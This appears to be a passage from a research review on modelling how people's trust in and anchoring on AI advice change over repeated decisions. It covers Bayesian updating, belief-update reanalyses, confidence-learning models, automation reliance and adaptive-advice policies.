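To estimate S, the researchers asked people before each task what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Under the rule, the gap between the two replies is 1 ÷ (S + 1). If someone's belief would be 80 per cent after a right answer and 60 per cent after a wrong one, the gap is 0.2, so S is 4.

People's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule implies. A regression of the reported changes on the changes implied by the rule gave a slope of 0.52, where a slope of 1 would mean full updating. Other ways of handling incoherent replies to the hypothetical questions gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

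This benchmark assumes that people can predict their own reactions. Suppose someone's S is really 10, but they exaggerate their reactions and their replies imply an S of 4. Their first update will close 1/11 of the gap, less than half the benchmark's 1/5, even though they are following Bayes' theorem perfectly. Some of the apparent caution could therefore be an error in predicting one's own reactions.

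### What people bring to a new task

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 points higher in the next, or about 4 points in a simpler regression. Biswas and colleagues treat completely resetting beliefs between tasks as the rational benchmark. This seems too strict, because people thought they were using the same AI, and its performance on one task is some evidence of its general ability.

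Trusting people may also report high beliefs in every task, which would produce part of the correlation without any carry-over. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task gives better evidence of carry-over. It also predicted the next starting belief when the analysis left out people's reported beliefs, and stable differences between people can't explain this result because the experimenters randomised the order of the tasks.

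With confidence in one's own ability held constant, a belief about the AI that was 10 points higher raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21 per cent. Confidence 10 points higher lowered those odds by about 14 per cent.

These choices can be evidence of anchoring only if people saw the AI's answer before choosing. The original paper lists that answer among the feedback people saw afterwards, whereas the later reanalysis describes them as seeing it before. If the original description is right, the answer couldn't have anchored their decisions about whether to hand over a case.

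### Reports that don't move

In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same three researchers reanalysed the experiment and found that 67.3 per cent of the belief reports were identical to the one before. About another 9 per cent changed by less than five points. The Beta-Bernoulli rule would have left only about 5 per cent of reports unchanged.

The average slope of about half therefore combines many reports that didn't move with a smaller number that moved a lot. The reanalysis recalculated the slope for increasingly narrow subsets of the data.

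| Reports included | Slope against the Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|
| All | 0.494 |
| Excluding series best described by no change at all | 0.682 |
| Only series with at least two changes | 0.719 |
| Only the reports that changed | 0.949 |

The last figure leaves out every occasion on which people didn't change their beliefs, and those occasions are part of how they respond to evidence. So although the figure is close to 1, it doesn't show that people learn in a nearly Bayesian way once they start learning.

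Suppose an AI gets four answers right in a row, and by Bayes' theorem each should raise a person's belief by 4 points. The person learns at half that rate, so their private belief rises by 2 points each time. They move the slider only when their belief is at least 4 points from their last report, so their reported changes are 0, 4, 0 and 4. The total is half what it should be, but the two nonzero changes match the benchmark exactly. Someone who ignored the first and third answers and followed Bayes' theorem on the others would report the same four changes.

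*The Belief Update Gate* makes the same reservation and treats 0.949 as a description of the data, not an estimate of a learning rate. People might leave the slider where it was because they are rounding, are tired or get no reward for small corrections.

People were more likely to change their reported belief about the AI when the outcome surprised them. The odds of a change were about 3.8 times as high when the gap between belief and outcome was as large as possible as when there was no gap. When a report changed, it moved by about a fifth of the gap, so a person who put the AI's chance of success at 80 per cent and saw it fail would lower that figure by roughly 15 points.

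Some participants kept the slider still without a good reason. Those who never changed a report in 30 trials started about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy and were still about that far off at the end of each task. The others started equally far off but finished about 21 points away. Both groups had seen equally surprising outcomes.

The reanalysis also fitted 18 models to 656 series of ten reports. Thirteen of these could generate a whole series from the starting belief and the AI's results. Among the 13, a model in which the belief never changes fitted best for 233 series, and the plain Beta-Bernoulli rule for only six. The strongest model with any learning in it, best for 171 series, was a prediction-error rule:

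new belief = old belief + learning rate × (outcome − old belief)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the model allows a different learning rate for each. With a fixed learning rate, each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier ones. Discounting earlier outcomes is a mistake if the AI's accuracy is constant, but useful if it may have changed.

Ten reports are too few to tell such models apart. When the researchers simulated people who followed the good-and-bad-news rule, their method identified the right model only 40 per cent of the time, and for several other models the figure was below 10 per cent. The statistical criterion also favours models with no adjustable parameters, including the no-change model. So the results are strong evidence against the plain Beta-Bernoulli rule as a description of what people report, but they don't establish what should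 replace it.

### Learning what the AI's confidence means

A single belief about accuracy leaves out something many AIs display, which is how confident they are in each answer. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, model how people learn to interpret that figure. They work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 2.2 and 10 per cent becomes −2.2. Perceived accuracy is then a straight line:

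log-odds of perceived accuracy = intercept + slope × log-odds of stated confidence

The intercept is the person's general trust in the AI, and the slope is how much they respond to its stated confidence. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 mean the person takes the AI's confidence at face value. A negative slope means they trust the AI less when it is more confident.

After each case, the person compares what they expected with what happened and adjusts both numbers:

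prediction error = outcome − perceived accuracy

new intercept = old intercept + learning rate × prediction error

new slope = old slope + learning rate × prediction error × log-odds of stated confidence

Suppose the intercept is 0.60 and the slope is 0.69, the average starting values the researchers inferred for their participants. Let both learning rates be 0.18, which is the centre of the range the researchers assumed before fitting, not an estimate from the data. The AI gives an answer with 90 per cent confidence, or log-odds of about 2.2. The log-odds of perceived accuracy are then 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.2, or about 2.12, which is a probability of 0.89.

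The answer is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.89. The intercept falls by 0.18 × 0.89 to 0.44, and the slope falls by 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.2 to 0.34. The next time the AI claims 90 per cent confidence, the person puts its accuracy at 0.76. The error also changes how accurate they expect the AI to be at other levels of confidence.

| AI's stated confidence | Perceived accuracy before the error | After the error |
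|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.76 |

After one confident mistake by the AI, its least confident answers seem more accurate to the person. This follows from the flatter slope, since someone who no longer trusts the AI's high confidence has less reason to treat its low confidence as a sign of error. In a model with only one belief about accuracy, the mistake would lower all three figures.

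Li and Steyvers tested the model with 200 online participants, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and how confident it was. They said whether the AI was right and were immediately told the answer. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help them decide. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence.

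| Pattern | Best point at which to start believing the AI | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 50%, believing it only below this | 42% | 69% |

People learned the first three patterns well. Based on the fitted intercepts and slopes, by the last trial they believed the overconfident AI when its confidence was above about 66 per cent, and the underconfident one when its confidence was above about 29 per cent.

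The participants' task was easier than the labels suggest, because the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers far more sharply than the stated percentages implied. Based on the published distributions, the "standard" AI was right about 96 per cent of the time when its stated confidence was 60 per cent. Participants mainly had to find a cut-off between right and wrong answers rather than learn a scale. Yet by the end, the line fitted to their judgements still put the accuracy of those 60 per cent answers at only about 80 per cent.

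Of the people who saw the reversed pattern, 44 per cent failed to learn it, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups. The researchers counted a pattern as learned if accuracy was above 60 per cent over the last 20 trials. Li and Steyvers attribute the higher failure rate to people's difficulty in overriding the assumption that confidence signals accuracy. However, the average slope among those who failed started out positive and was 0.01 by the end. On average, they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not come to treat it as a bad one.

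The fitted learning rates for the slope were much higher among people who learned the reversed pattern than among the others. After an AI error, the rate was 0.50 for those who learned it and 0.015 for the others. This difference adds little evidence beyond the original result, because the researchers grouped people by how much they had learned and then estimated the rates from the same choices.

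The rates also differed between the groups. With the overconfident AI, errors reduced general trust faster than successes raised it (0.46 against 0.29), while with the underconfident AI, successes had the larger effect (0.51 against 0.14). Li and Steyvers think this shows that people prioritize the most informative feedback. But people can't know which feedback is informative until they have begun to learn the pattern, and the model applies these rates from the first trial. The differences may partly result from fitting the equations to the observed curve.

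Overall, the model matched 75 per cent of individual choices. It is the most detailed account so far of how trust in an AI's confidence develops, though the paper doesn't compare it with rival learning rules. Participants also couldn't judge the dots for themselves, so they had no opinion of their own for the AI to influence.

### An early model of handing over control

Two older models come closer to predicting what people do. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) wanted to explain when industrial plant operators switch between automatic and manual control. Decision field theory describes how a preference builds up within a single decision, much like the evidence accumulation models used for response times. Gao and Lee extended it to a series of decisions in which each choice affects what the operator learns next.

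In the model, the operator first updates a belief about how well the automation works, moving it part of the way towards the performance they observe. Trust then moves part of the way towards that belief. The operator's confidence in their own manual control changes in the same way, and their preference for the automation is trust minus self-confidence. They switch to manual control only when this preference falls below a negative threshold, and switch back to automation only when it rises above a positive one.

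The two delays and the threshold make operators slow to react. Suppose, in an invented example on a scale from 0 to 1, that the automation's performance drops from 1 to 0.2 while the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6. At each step, belief moves halfway to performance, and trust then moves halfway to belief. The operator takes over once trust is more than 0.27 below self-confidence. Gao and Lee found that these rates and this threshold suited their data. Ignoring random variation, trust falls to 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.29, so the operator takes over at the fifth step.

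If the automation then recovers completely, an operator who can still see its performance goes back to it after another five steps. If they can see its performance only while using it, their belief just drifts back towards their initial one. When the drift closes one fiftieth of the gap per step, a setting that also suited the data, they return after about 90 steps. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust recovered quickly after faults in some earlier experiments and not in others. The same could happen to a person who stops opening an AI's recommendations and so never finds out that it has improved.

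Their data came from 24 people running a simulated orange juice plant, in which faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls. Half of the operators heard sounds that reflected the plant's state, and the others heard meaningless noise. In the four conditions, the model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in how much operators used the automation.

This is a good fit, but the researchers chose the settings partly by searching for values that fitted the same data. The fit is also little evidence for the delays. In the researchers' own checks on the condition with the best result (79 per cent), removing the delay in trust gave 77 per cent, and removing the delay in belief gave 80 per cent. Plots of the operators' ratings show trust falling and recovering gradually, which is better evidence that it has some inertia. The experiment did not test the prediction about hidden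 performance, because every trial began under automatic control and the researchers treated the automation's performance as always visible.

Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, point out that the theory includes no knowledge of the task and so can't predict how well a person will perform. The theory also doesn't represent an AI's answer to a particular case. It describes an operator choosing between two ways of running a plant, whereas a radiologist who sees "fractured" on the screen has a specific answer to accept or reject.

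### Hidden states of trust

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) models whether a person accepts each of the AI's answers. It uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the person is always in one of a few states of trust that nobody can observe directly. One equation gives the chance of starting in each state, based on the person's background and the first case. A second gives the chance of moving to another state, based on the new case and what happened in the previous one. A third gives the chance of accepting the AI's answer in each state.

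The researchers fitted the model to data from 245 online workers, who each predicted whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI recommended an answer from the start and was right in 15 of the 20 cases. Workers learned the right answer after each case. They gained 10 points for a correct answer, and for a mistake some lost 5 points and others lost 20. A version of the model with three states fitted the data best.

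Li and colleagues tested their model on workers whose data they hadn't used to fit it, which is a harder test than Gao and Lee's. It predicted individual decisions better than three general-purpose machine learning methods, a model of people weighing benefits against drawbacks, and an earlier equation for trust. Removing the previous case's feedback from either the model's equation for trust or its equation for acceptance made the predictions clearly worse. Recent experience with the AI therefore helps to predict the next decision, at least when people learn the outcome straight away.

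It is less clear that the hidden states represent trust. The workers never rated their trust, and the researchers named the states "low", "medium" and "high" afterwards, based on how often workers in each state accepted the AI's answer. Some of the fitted movements between states look odd under those names. Workers in the "low" state were 23 percentage points less likely to move up to "medium" after accepting a right answer than after accepting a wrong one. The result for the "high" state makes more sense, as workers were 15 points more likely to stay there after accepting a right answer.

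The states may also reflect a lot of ordinary agreement, because the model counts every match with the AI's answer as acceptance, even if the worker would have given that answer anyway. Workers did five practice cases without the AI, but the model doesn't use those to estimate what they would have answered alone. Tejeda and colleagues did estimate this for their photographs.

### What each model has been tested on

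No study has fitted all these models to the same decisions, so their results can't be ranked. The table lists the evidence for each model and some conditions the studies didn't cover.

| Model | What persists between cases | Evidence | Not tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief adjustment | Belief in a claim | Judgements of conflicting evidence, including in accounting | An AI's record of right and wrong answers |
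| Beta-Bernoulli rule | Believed accuracy and the strength of that belief | 7,200 belief reports, which it fits poorly | Series without feedback |
| Li and Steyvers | General trust and sensitivity to confidence | 200 people judging whether an AI was right | Cases that people can judge themselves |
| Gao and Lee | Beliefs, trust, self-confidence and preference | 24 operators of a simulated plant | Recommendations on individual cases |
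| Li and colleagues | One of three hidden states | 245 people's income predictions | Experts, or series without feedback |

The lack of tests without feedback matters because many people who work with an AI rarely find out whether it was right. Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people may learn quite differently without feedback, since students who got none relied on a chatbot about equally whether its earlier answers had been right or wrong. A prediction-error rule can't be applied directly to such cases, because there is no outcome to compare with the person's expectation.

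The models also represent the AI's influence almost entirely through beliefs, trust or preference. None separately measures how strongly the AI's displayed answer pulls a person's judgement of the case, so they can't be used to distinguish growing trust from growing anchoring. Doing that would require a model that includes both.

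## The case for a model that changes over the series

Two people can follow an AI equally often over a series of cases for different reasons. One has an anchoring bias and gives the AI's answers too much weight every time, despite knowing how accurate it is. The other weights the answers correctly for how accurate they believe the AI to be, but that belief started too high and is still falling. More experience or a better briefing would correct this out-of-date belief. A static measure averages over the whole series, so it can give both people the same score. To tell them apart, researchers need a model in which the belief can change while the anchoring bias stays fixed, and an experiment that provides the right data.

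### A minimal model

The model below is an invented illustration, though researchers have used each of its parts. It takes the biased Bayesian model of yes-or-no decisions, lets the AI's believed accuracy change, and adds a term for the person's previous answer:

log-odds of answering "yes" = own evidence ± β × log-odds of the AI's believed accuracy + κ × previous answer

The sign is plus when the AI says "yes" and minus when it says "no". The previous answer counts as 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", so people tend to repeat their last answer if the carry-over weight (κ) is positive and to switch if it is negative. After each case, the person learns whether the AI was right and updates their estimate of the AI's accuracy by the Beta-Bernoulli rule.

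In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) build a similar model of people choosing between two slot machines. One part learns how well each machine pays, and the other tracks which machine the person has been choosing. Without the second part, a habit of pressing the same button could be mistaken for a belief that the machine pays well. The carry-over term, κ, serves the same purpose here. If the AI's answers come in runs, people who repeat their own answers will often match it by chance, and without κ those matches would count toward β.

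In this example, κ is 0 and the true β is 1. An experimenter tells someone that the AI is 85 per cent accurate, and the person holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on 10 cases (S = 10). The AI is actually right 60 per cent of the time. If its errors are evenly spread, the believed accuracy falls to (8.5 + 6) ÷ 20 = 0.725 after 10 cases and (8.5 + 18) ÷ 40 ≈ 0.66 after 30.

Suppose an analyst assumes that the person knows the AI's actual accuracy of 0.60, which has log-odds of 0.41. On one case, the facts favour the answer opposite to the AI's by 2.5 to 1. At the start of the series, the person thinks the odds that the AI is right are 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or 5.7. The odds that the person follows the AI on this case are therefore 5.7 ÷ 2.5, or 2.3, which is a 69 per cent chance. The analyst allows for the facts of the case, finds that the AI's answer contributed log-odds of 1.73, and divides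 by 0.41 to get a β of 4.3.

| Cases seen | Believed accuracy | Chance of following the AI on this case | β inferred if the analyst assumes 60% | β inferred if the analyst assumes 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 69% | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.725 | 51% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 44% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 40% | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The inferred β in the fourth column averages about 2.4 over the first 30 cases. Someone who knew the AI's accuracy and anchored with a β of 2.4 throughout would get the same score. If the analyst instead uses the accuracy the person was told, as in the last column, the same person seems to start out unbiased and then underuse the AI more and more.

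Without feedback, the believed accuracy stays at 0.85 and the β in the fourth column stays at 4.3, however long the series lasts. A researcher might conclude that experience does not reduce the bias, even though the person has had no experience that shows how accurate the AI is.

An analyst can make the opposite mistake when the AI is very accurate. Suppose a person has a true β of 2 and starts out believing that the AI is 70 per cent accurate, again with S = 10, but the AI is actually right 90 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes 90 per cent would infer a β of 0.8 at first and 1.6 after 30 cases. The person's anchoring bias, which was there from the start, would look like underuse at first and then seem to develop with practice.

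Luck can also create false differences between people. In the first example, about one person in six would see the AI get at least 8 of its first 10 cases right, and about one in six would see it get 4 or fewer. The apparent β would be 3.8 for someone who saw 8 and 1.3 for someone who saw 4, although the true value is 1 for both. A researcher might then look for a personality trait to explain the difference.

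The same luck allows a simple test that needs no model. If people are learning, those who happened to see more early successes should follow the AI more on later cases, whereas under a fixed pull their early luck should make no difference.

Research on confidence offers a precedent for this argument. Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022), in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, examined the M-ratio, a standard measure of how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, which ignores how long they take to decide. When 32 people judged the direction of moving dots, their average M-ratio was 0.74 when told to be fast and 0.51 when told to be accurate. Hurried people make more premature errors, which are easy to notice afterwards, so they seem to have better insight into their own accuracy. A measure from an evidence accumulation model, which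 separates caution from insight, did not differ significantly between the two instructions.

The parallel is only partial, because that model describes changes within a single decision, not over a series. A non-significant difference among 32 people also doesn't prove that the second measure is free of the problem. But the study shows that a widely used static score can change for reasons unrelated to what it is supposed to measure.

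### Why choices alone are not enough

Adding a changing belief to the model isn't enough to identify β. As in the biased Bayesian model, a single choice depends only on the product of β and the log-odds of the AI's believed accuracy. That product is about 1.7 both when β is 1 and the believed accuracy is 0.85, and when β is 2 and the believed accuracy is 0.70.

A series with feedback helps in principle, because the belief should approach the AI's true accuracy and leave β as the only unknown. In practice this can take a very long time. Compare the person in the first example with someone who has a β of 1.5, starts with a belief of 0.76 and learns faster (S = 5):

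| Cases seen | Product for β = 1, start 0.85, S = 10 | Product for β = 1.5, start 0.76, S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| After very many cases | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Over the first 30 cases, the two people's chances of following the AI never differ by more than 2 percentage points. After both have finished learning, their chances differ by at most about 5 points. An analyst would need roughly 400 further decisions from one person for a 5-point gap to be twice its standard error.

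Researchers can get around this by asking people what they believe. If someone puts the AI's accuracy at 76 per cent, the analyst can divide the product by the log-odds of 0.76 to obtain β. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people gave an unaided answer on every case, saw the AI's answer and confidence, revised their own, received feedback and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. This design provides much of the data the model needs, though a trust rating of 7 doesn't necessarily mean a believed accuracy of 70 per cent. Reports can also lag behind beliefs, which may be why many reports in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues didn't change.

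Changing the AI's accuracy partway through also helps. Suppose it rises from 60 to 90 per cent, and both people in the last table eventually learn this. The AI's answer now multiplies the odds by 9 for the person with a β of 1, and by 27 for the person with a β of 1.5. On a case where the facts are 15 to 1 against the AI, the first person follows it 38 per cent of the time and the second 64 per cent. This gap is much easier to detect than one of 5 points. The method works only if people's beliefs come to match the AI's record, because someone with a β of 1 who believed the AI was 96 per cent accurate would behave like the second person.

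Probe trials measure the product at chosen moments, so using them early and late in the series would show whether the pull has changed. However, giving feedback on a probe shows the person an extra error. In the first example, one error at the start would lower the believed accuracy from 0.85 to 0.77 and the product from 1.73 to 1.22. Experimenters could withhold feedback on the probes, provided they also withhold it on some ordinary cases so that the probes don't stand out.

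Finally, unaided trials show how strong people's own evidence is and how much their previous answer affects the next one.

### Testing the model before using it

Parameter recovery tests whether an experiment can measure a model's parameters. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes it in four steps. Researchers fit the model to real responses, simulate new responses from the fitted values, fit the model to the simulated responses, and compare the two sets of values. If the values don't match, the experiment can't measure them reliably, however well the model fits. For the minimal model, a simulation of 30 choices with feedback would almost certainly fail to recover β. Researchers could then add belief reports or a change in accuracy and repeat the simulation before recruiting anyone.

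Model recovery tests whether the analysis can identify which of several models produced the data. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, a paper from another field, ran this test on 120 artificial data sets from each of two models. The analysis picked the right model for 104 of the sets from one and 101 of the sets from the other. Recovery was much worse for the reanalysis in *The Belief Update Gate*, which used a short series of belief reports.

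Wilson and Collins advise researchers to give rival models a real chance and to put equal effort into fitting them. For anchoring, the rivals should include a model with a fixed β and an accurate belief, one with a changing belief and β held at 1, one with both a free β and a changing belief, and one in which people repeat their answers and ignore the AI's record. A fair comparison also has to penalise extra parameters. Under the BIC, a common criterion, an extra parameter in a model of 30 choices is worth including only if it makes the data at least about 5.5 times as probable.

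They also warn that modelling rarely tells researchers much when simpler analyses show no sign of the effect. If people follow the AI as often on the last ten cases as on the first ten, and their early luck makes no difference, researchers should have little confidence in a fitted learning rate.

A further test is to predict choices the model was not fitted to. Predicting randomly omitted cases is fairly easy, because the cases on either side show how much the person was relying on the AI then. It is harder to fit the model to the first 30 cases and predict what happens after the AI improves. A model with a fixed pull predicts no change, while a learning model predicts that people will follow the AI more. Even this test can't distinguish two models that always give the same product of β and belief.

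### Learning from remembered cases

The minimal model reduces the AI's whole record to one number. *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents* (Gonzalez, 2023) describes instance-based learning theory, which Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues proposed in 2003. The theory holds that people learn from individual experiences, which they remember and later partly forget. An "instance" combines a situation, an action and its result. When a new case arrives, people recall similar instances, use them to estimate the value of each option, choose an option, and store what happened.

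The theory uses equations from ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and thought. Each instance has an activation, which is higher if it is recent, frequent or similar to the present case. Leaving out random noise, for something that happened once:

activation = ln(time since it happened^−0.5) − penalty for differences from the present case

The probability of retrieving an instance rises with its activation, and an option's expected value is the average of its past results weighted by these probabilities.

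Suppose a radiologist remembers following the AI on three similar scans. The AI was wrong one case ago, right four cases ago and right nine cases ago. With a neutral setting for how sharply retrieval favours the most active memories, the three memories have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.33. The two successes make up 0.83 of the total weight of 1.83, so the radiologist expects the AI to be right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent from a simple count.

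If the recent error had involved a completely different kind of scan, the mismatch penalty could cut its weight from 1 to 0.37, and the expected accuracy would be 69 per cent. Trust can therefore vary from one kind of case to another. A model with a single belief about accuracy can't represent this variation, which seems to matter in Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments, where the AI made errors on only one kind of sample.

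The theory may also help explain why people rely too much on a very good AI. Gonzalez cites a well-known finding that people who learn from experience act as if rare events were rarer than they are. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, someone who recalls ten random cases has a 60 per cent chance of recalling no errors, and would then treat the AI as infallible until its next error.

Gonzalez argues more broadly that optimal learning rules are a poor guide to how people behave in changing situations, because people forget, learn slowly and cope badly with delayed feedback. A system that helps people therefore needs a model that can predict their mistakes. Gonzalez cites cybersecurity research in which algorithms produced better defences when they used a model of human choices than when they assumed people were rational.

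Most of the supporting evidence, though, comes from tasks such as gambling, navigation and resource allocation, not from people taking an AI's advice. Gonzalez also says the theory's accounts of recognition and feedback are its least developed parts, and that researchers too often compare a model's average choices with people's. Gonzalez wants them to test whether the model matches individuals' choices and reproduces the mental process behind them.

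Researchers have started to apply the theory to AI assistance. *CoAX* (2026) uses it to model how people make decisions with the help of an AI's explanations, with a version for each reasoning strategy the same researchers had identified in an earlier study. A model of anchoring would need a further addition, because remembered successes can explain why someone expects the AI to be right, but not why a displayed answer might pull their judgement more than that expectation justifies.

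### Objections

The most obvious objection to dynamic models is that they have too many parameters for the data. Li and Steyvers estimate six for each person from 50 yes-or-no judgements. The minimal model has four (β, κ, the starting belief and S), without allowing for differences in skill.

The usual response is to fit everyone together in a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's values partly from their own choices and partly from the group's. Extreme estimates based on few choices then move towards the average. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas say that this gives more precise estimates and improves the recovery of individual differences. But it can't solve the problem with β. If everyone's choices reveal only a product of parameters, so does the group average, and the estimates may look precise only because of the analyst's starting assumptions.

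Instance-based models can instead keep the parameters the same and let people differ in what they have experienced. Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, did this for a search and rescue task in the video game Minecraft. Players had to decide whether to treat every victim they found or save the critical ones first. After each decision, the researchers replaced the model's choice and result in its memory with the player's, a technique called model tracing. They used default values for memory decay and the mismatch penalty, and found that the exact values had little effect on performance.

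This makes short series less of a problem. Bittel (2026), in *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans*, quotes Gonzalez as saying that such models start out little better than chance at predicting a person's choices, but have reached up to 95 per cent agreement after a few dozen decisions in some controlled tasks. The 95 per cent figure is a best case, and how much it means depends on how predictable the person is. If someone accepts 95 per cent of an AI's answers, a rule that always predicts acceptance does just as well. Using default values also means assuming that everyone forgets at the same rate, which may be wrong.

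Another objection is that simpler methods may predict people's choices equally well. Biswas and colleagues used ordinary regressions on people's previously reported beliefs and confidence to predict when they would hand a task to the AI. A regression that includes the case number could also reproduce the falling reliance in the first example. *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation*, a reply to Gonzalez and Heidari, goes further and argues that modern AI trained on records of human behaviour already models people implicitly, so the distinction between cognitive and data-driven models matters little in practice. It proposes judging systems by how well people and AI perform together, and designing AI to compensate for human limitations instead of reproducing them.

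This objection is strong if the aim is only to predict the next choice under familiar conditions, but weaker if someone has to choose a remedy. A person whose belief about the AI is out of date needs better information about it, while a person with a β of 2 may need to see the AI's answer later or not at all. A regression on the case number wouldn't distinguish between these two people, and it would predict that reliance keeps falling even if the AI improved. Adding the AI's recent results would fix the second problem, but it would turn the regression into a simple learning model.

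The two approaches can also be combined. In *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, Gonzalez and Malloy (2026) suggest using cognitive models to generate human-like data for training machine learning systems. *Cognitive AI*, by Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes combined models meant to predict who will stay engaged with a public health programme more accurately than LSTMs, the neural networks that Echterhoff and colleagues used to track reviewers' decisions. *Cognitive AI* presents this improvement as a goal and gives no figures.

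These models are also unlikely to work for open conversation with a chatbot. In the minimal model, the AI gives one answer and the person accepts or rejects it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when people and an AI exchange information repeatedly, the result can differ from what either would have said alone. Such an exchange has no fixed recommendation from which to measure the pull.

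Conversation also makes the model's terms harder to separate. If someone writes "I think this is a fracture, do you agree?", the AI's reply may depend on that opinion, so counting the reply as separate evidence would count the opinion twice. Researchers could still apply the model to conversations about a single yes-or-no question, such as those in Jones and colleagues' experiments, if they recorded the person's answer before and after the conversation. The model would be much harder to apply to an hour spent drafting a report with an AI.

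### Using models to decide when and how to advise

Dynamic models can also guide what an AI does. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, use one to decide when an AI should withhold its advice. They are concerned that people stop paying attention to a system that keeps telling them what they already know.

In their model, a person's engagement is the probability that they follow the advice. It falls by 30 per cent each time the AI gives advice the person didn't need. When the advice corrects an error, or the person ignores it and makes a mistake, engagement recovers 30 per cent of the distance to 1. Five unnecessary pieces of advice reduce engagement from 1 to 0.17, and one useful piece then raises it to 0.42. The AI can't observe engagement, so it infers the level from the person's results. It plans ahead using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for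 choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden.

In a simulation of 100 decisions, people were right 91 per cent of the time when the AI chose when to advise, 85 per cent when it always advised and 77 per cent when it never did. The advantage over always advising was smaller in a broader set of simulations, where the corresponding figures were 86.6, 83.6 and 65.1 per cent. It disappeared when people were right only 70 or 80 per cent of the time on familiar cases, because the best policy was then to advise every time.

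These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Steyvers and Mayer say they have not yet tested them on people. The model also assumes that the AI is never wrong, so it describes how people lose interest in good advice but cannot represent anchoring on bad advice. If the AI could make errors, it might have a second reason to stay silent, because people could anchor on a wrong recommendation.

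*Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) has since reported an experiment on a related problem. People made decisions of varying difficulty with an AI that offered advice on every trial, on random trials, or on trials selected to complement their own abilities. They could turn the advice off and on whenever they liked. Advice that seemed irrelevant could lead people to turn it off, and they were slow to turn it back on even when it would clearly have helped. Gao and Lee similarly predicted that people who can't see an automated system's performance will be slow to return to it. Mayer fitted a cognitive model to the decisions to turn the advice off and on, and used it in a POMDP that accounts for the risk of being switched off.

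The largest test of adaptive advice, reported in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), used reinforcement learning instead of a cognitive model. A program learned from recorded decisions which action led to the best results in each situation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues argue that researchers understand human-AI decisions too poorly to build their assumptions into a cognitive model. They cite the earlier assumption that explanations would help people judge when to rely on an AI, which turned out to be generally false.

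Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, given that person's health, goals and preferences. For each question, the program could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation only on request. It learned from data on 142 people who had received these kinds of help largely at random. It distinguished situations by the topic of the question, the participant's earlier performance, how much they enjoyed thinking (their "need for cognition"), and whether the AI was right.

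Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested the resulting policies. People were significantly more accurate with the policy designed for accuracy than with a recommendation and explanation on every question. In each experiment, only one of the two need-for-cognition groups was more accurate with this policy than the AI was. In the first, participants with a high need for cognition were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the AI and 59 per cent for people alone. In the second, participants with a low need for cognition were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the AI.

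The program also had information about when the AI was wrong, which a real system would lack. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. On those questions, the policy mostly withheld help or offered it only on request, which would protect people from a wrong answer no matter why they relied on the AI. In the first experiment, people who accepted every correct recommendation and got 59 per cent of the other questions right would have scored 88 per cent. A real system would have to use its own confidence instead, as in Rastogi and colleagues' rule for dividing up time.

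The experiments also provide only limited support for planning over a whole series. The accuracy policy accounted only for the current question, while a second policy planned ahead to improve people's later performance without help. The second policy beat the accuracy policy on that measure only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

In the second experiment, people in that group learned more when they saw explanations without recommendations than when they saw both, but they also relied more on the AI when it was wrong. Hiding the AI's recommendation therefore doesn't necessarily remove the AI's influence, and a model of anchoring may need to include the influence of explanations as well as recommendations.
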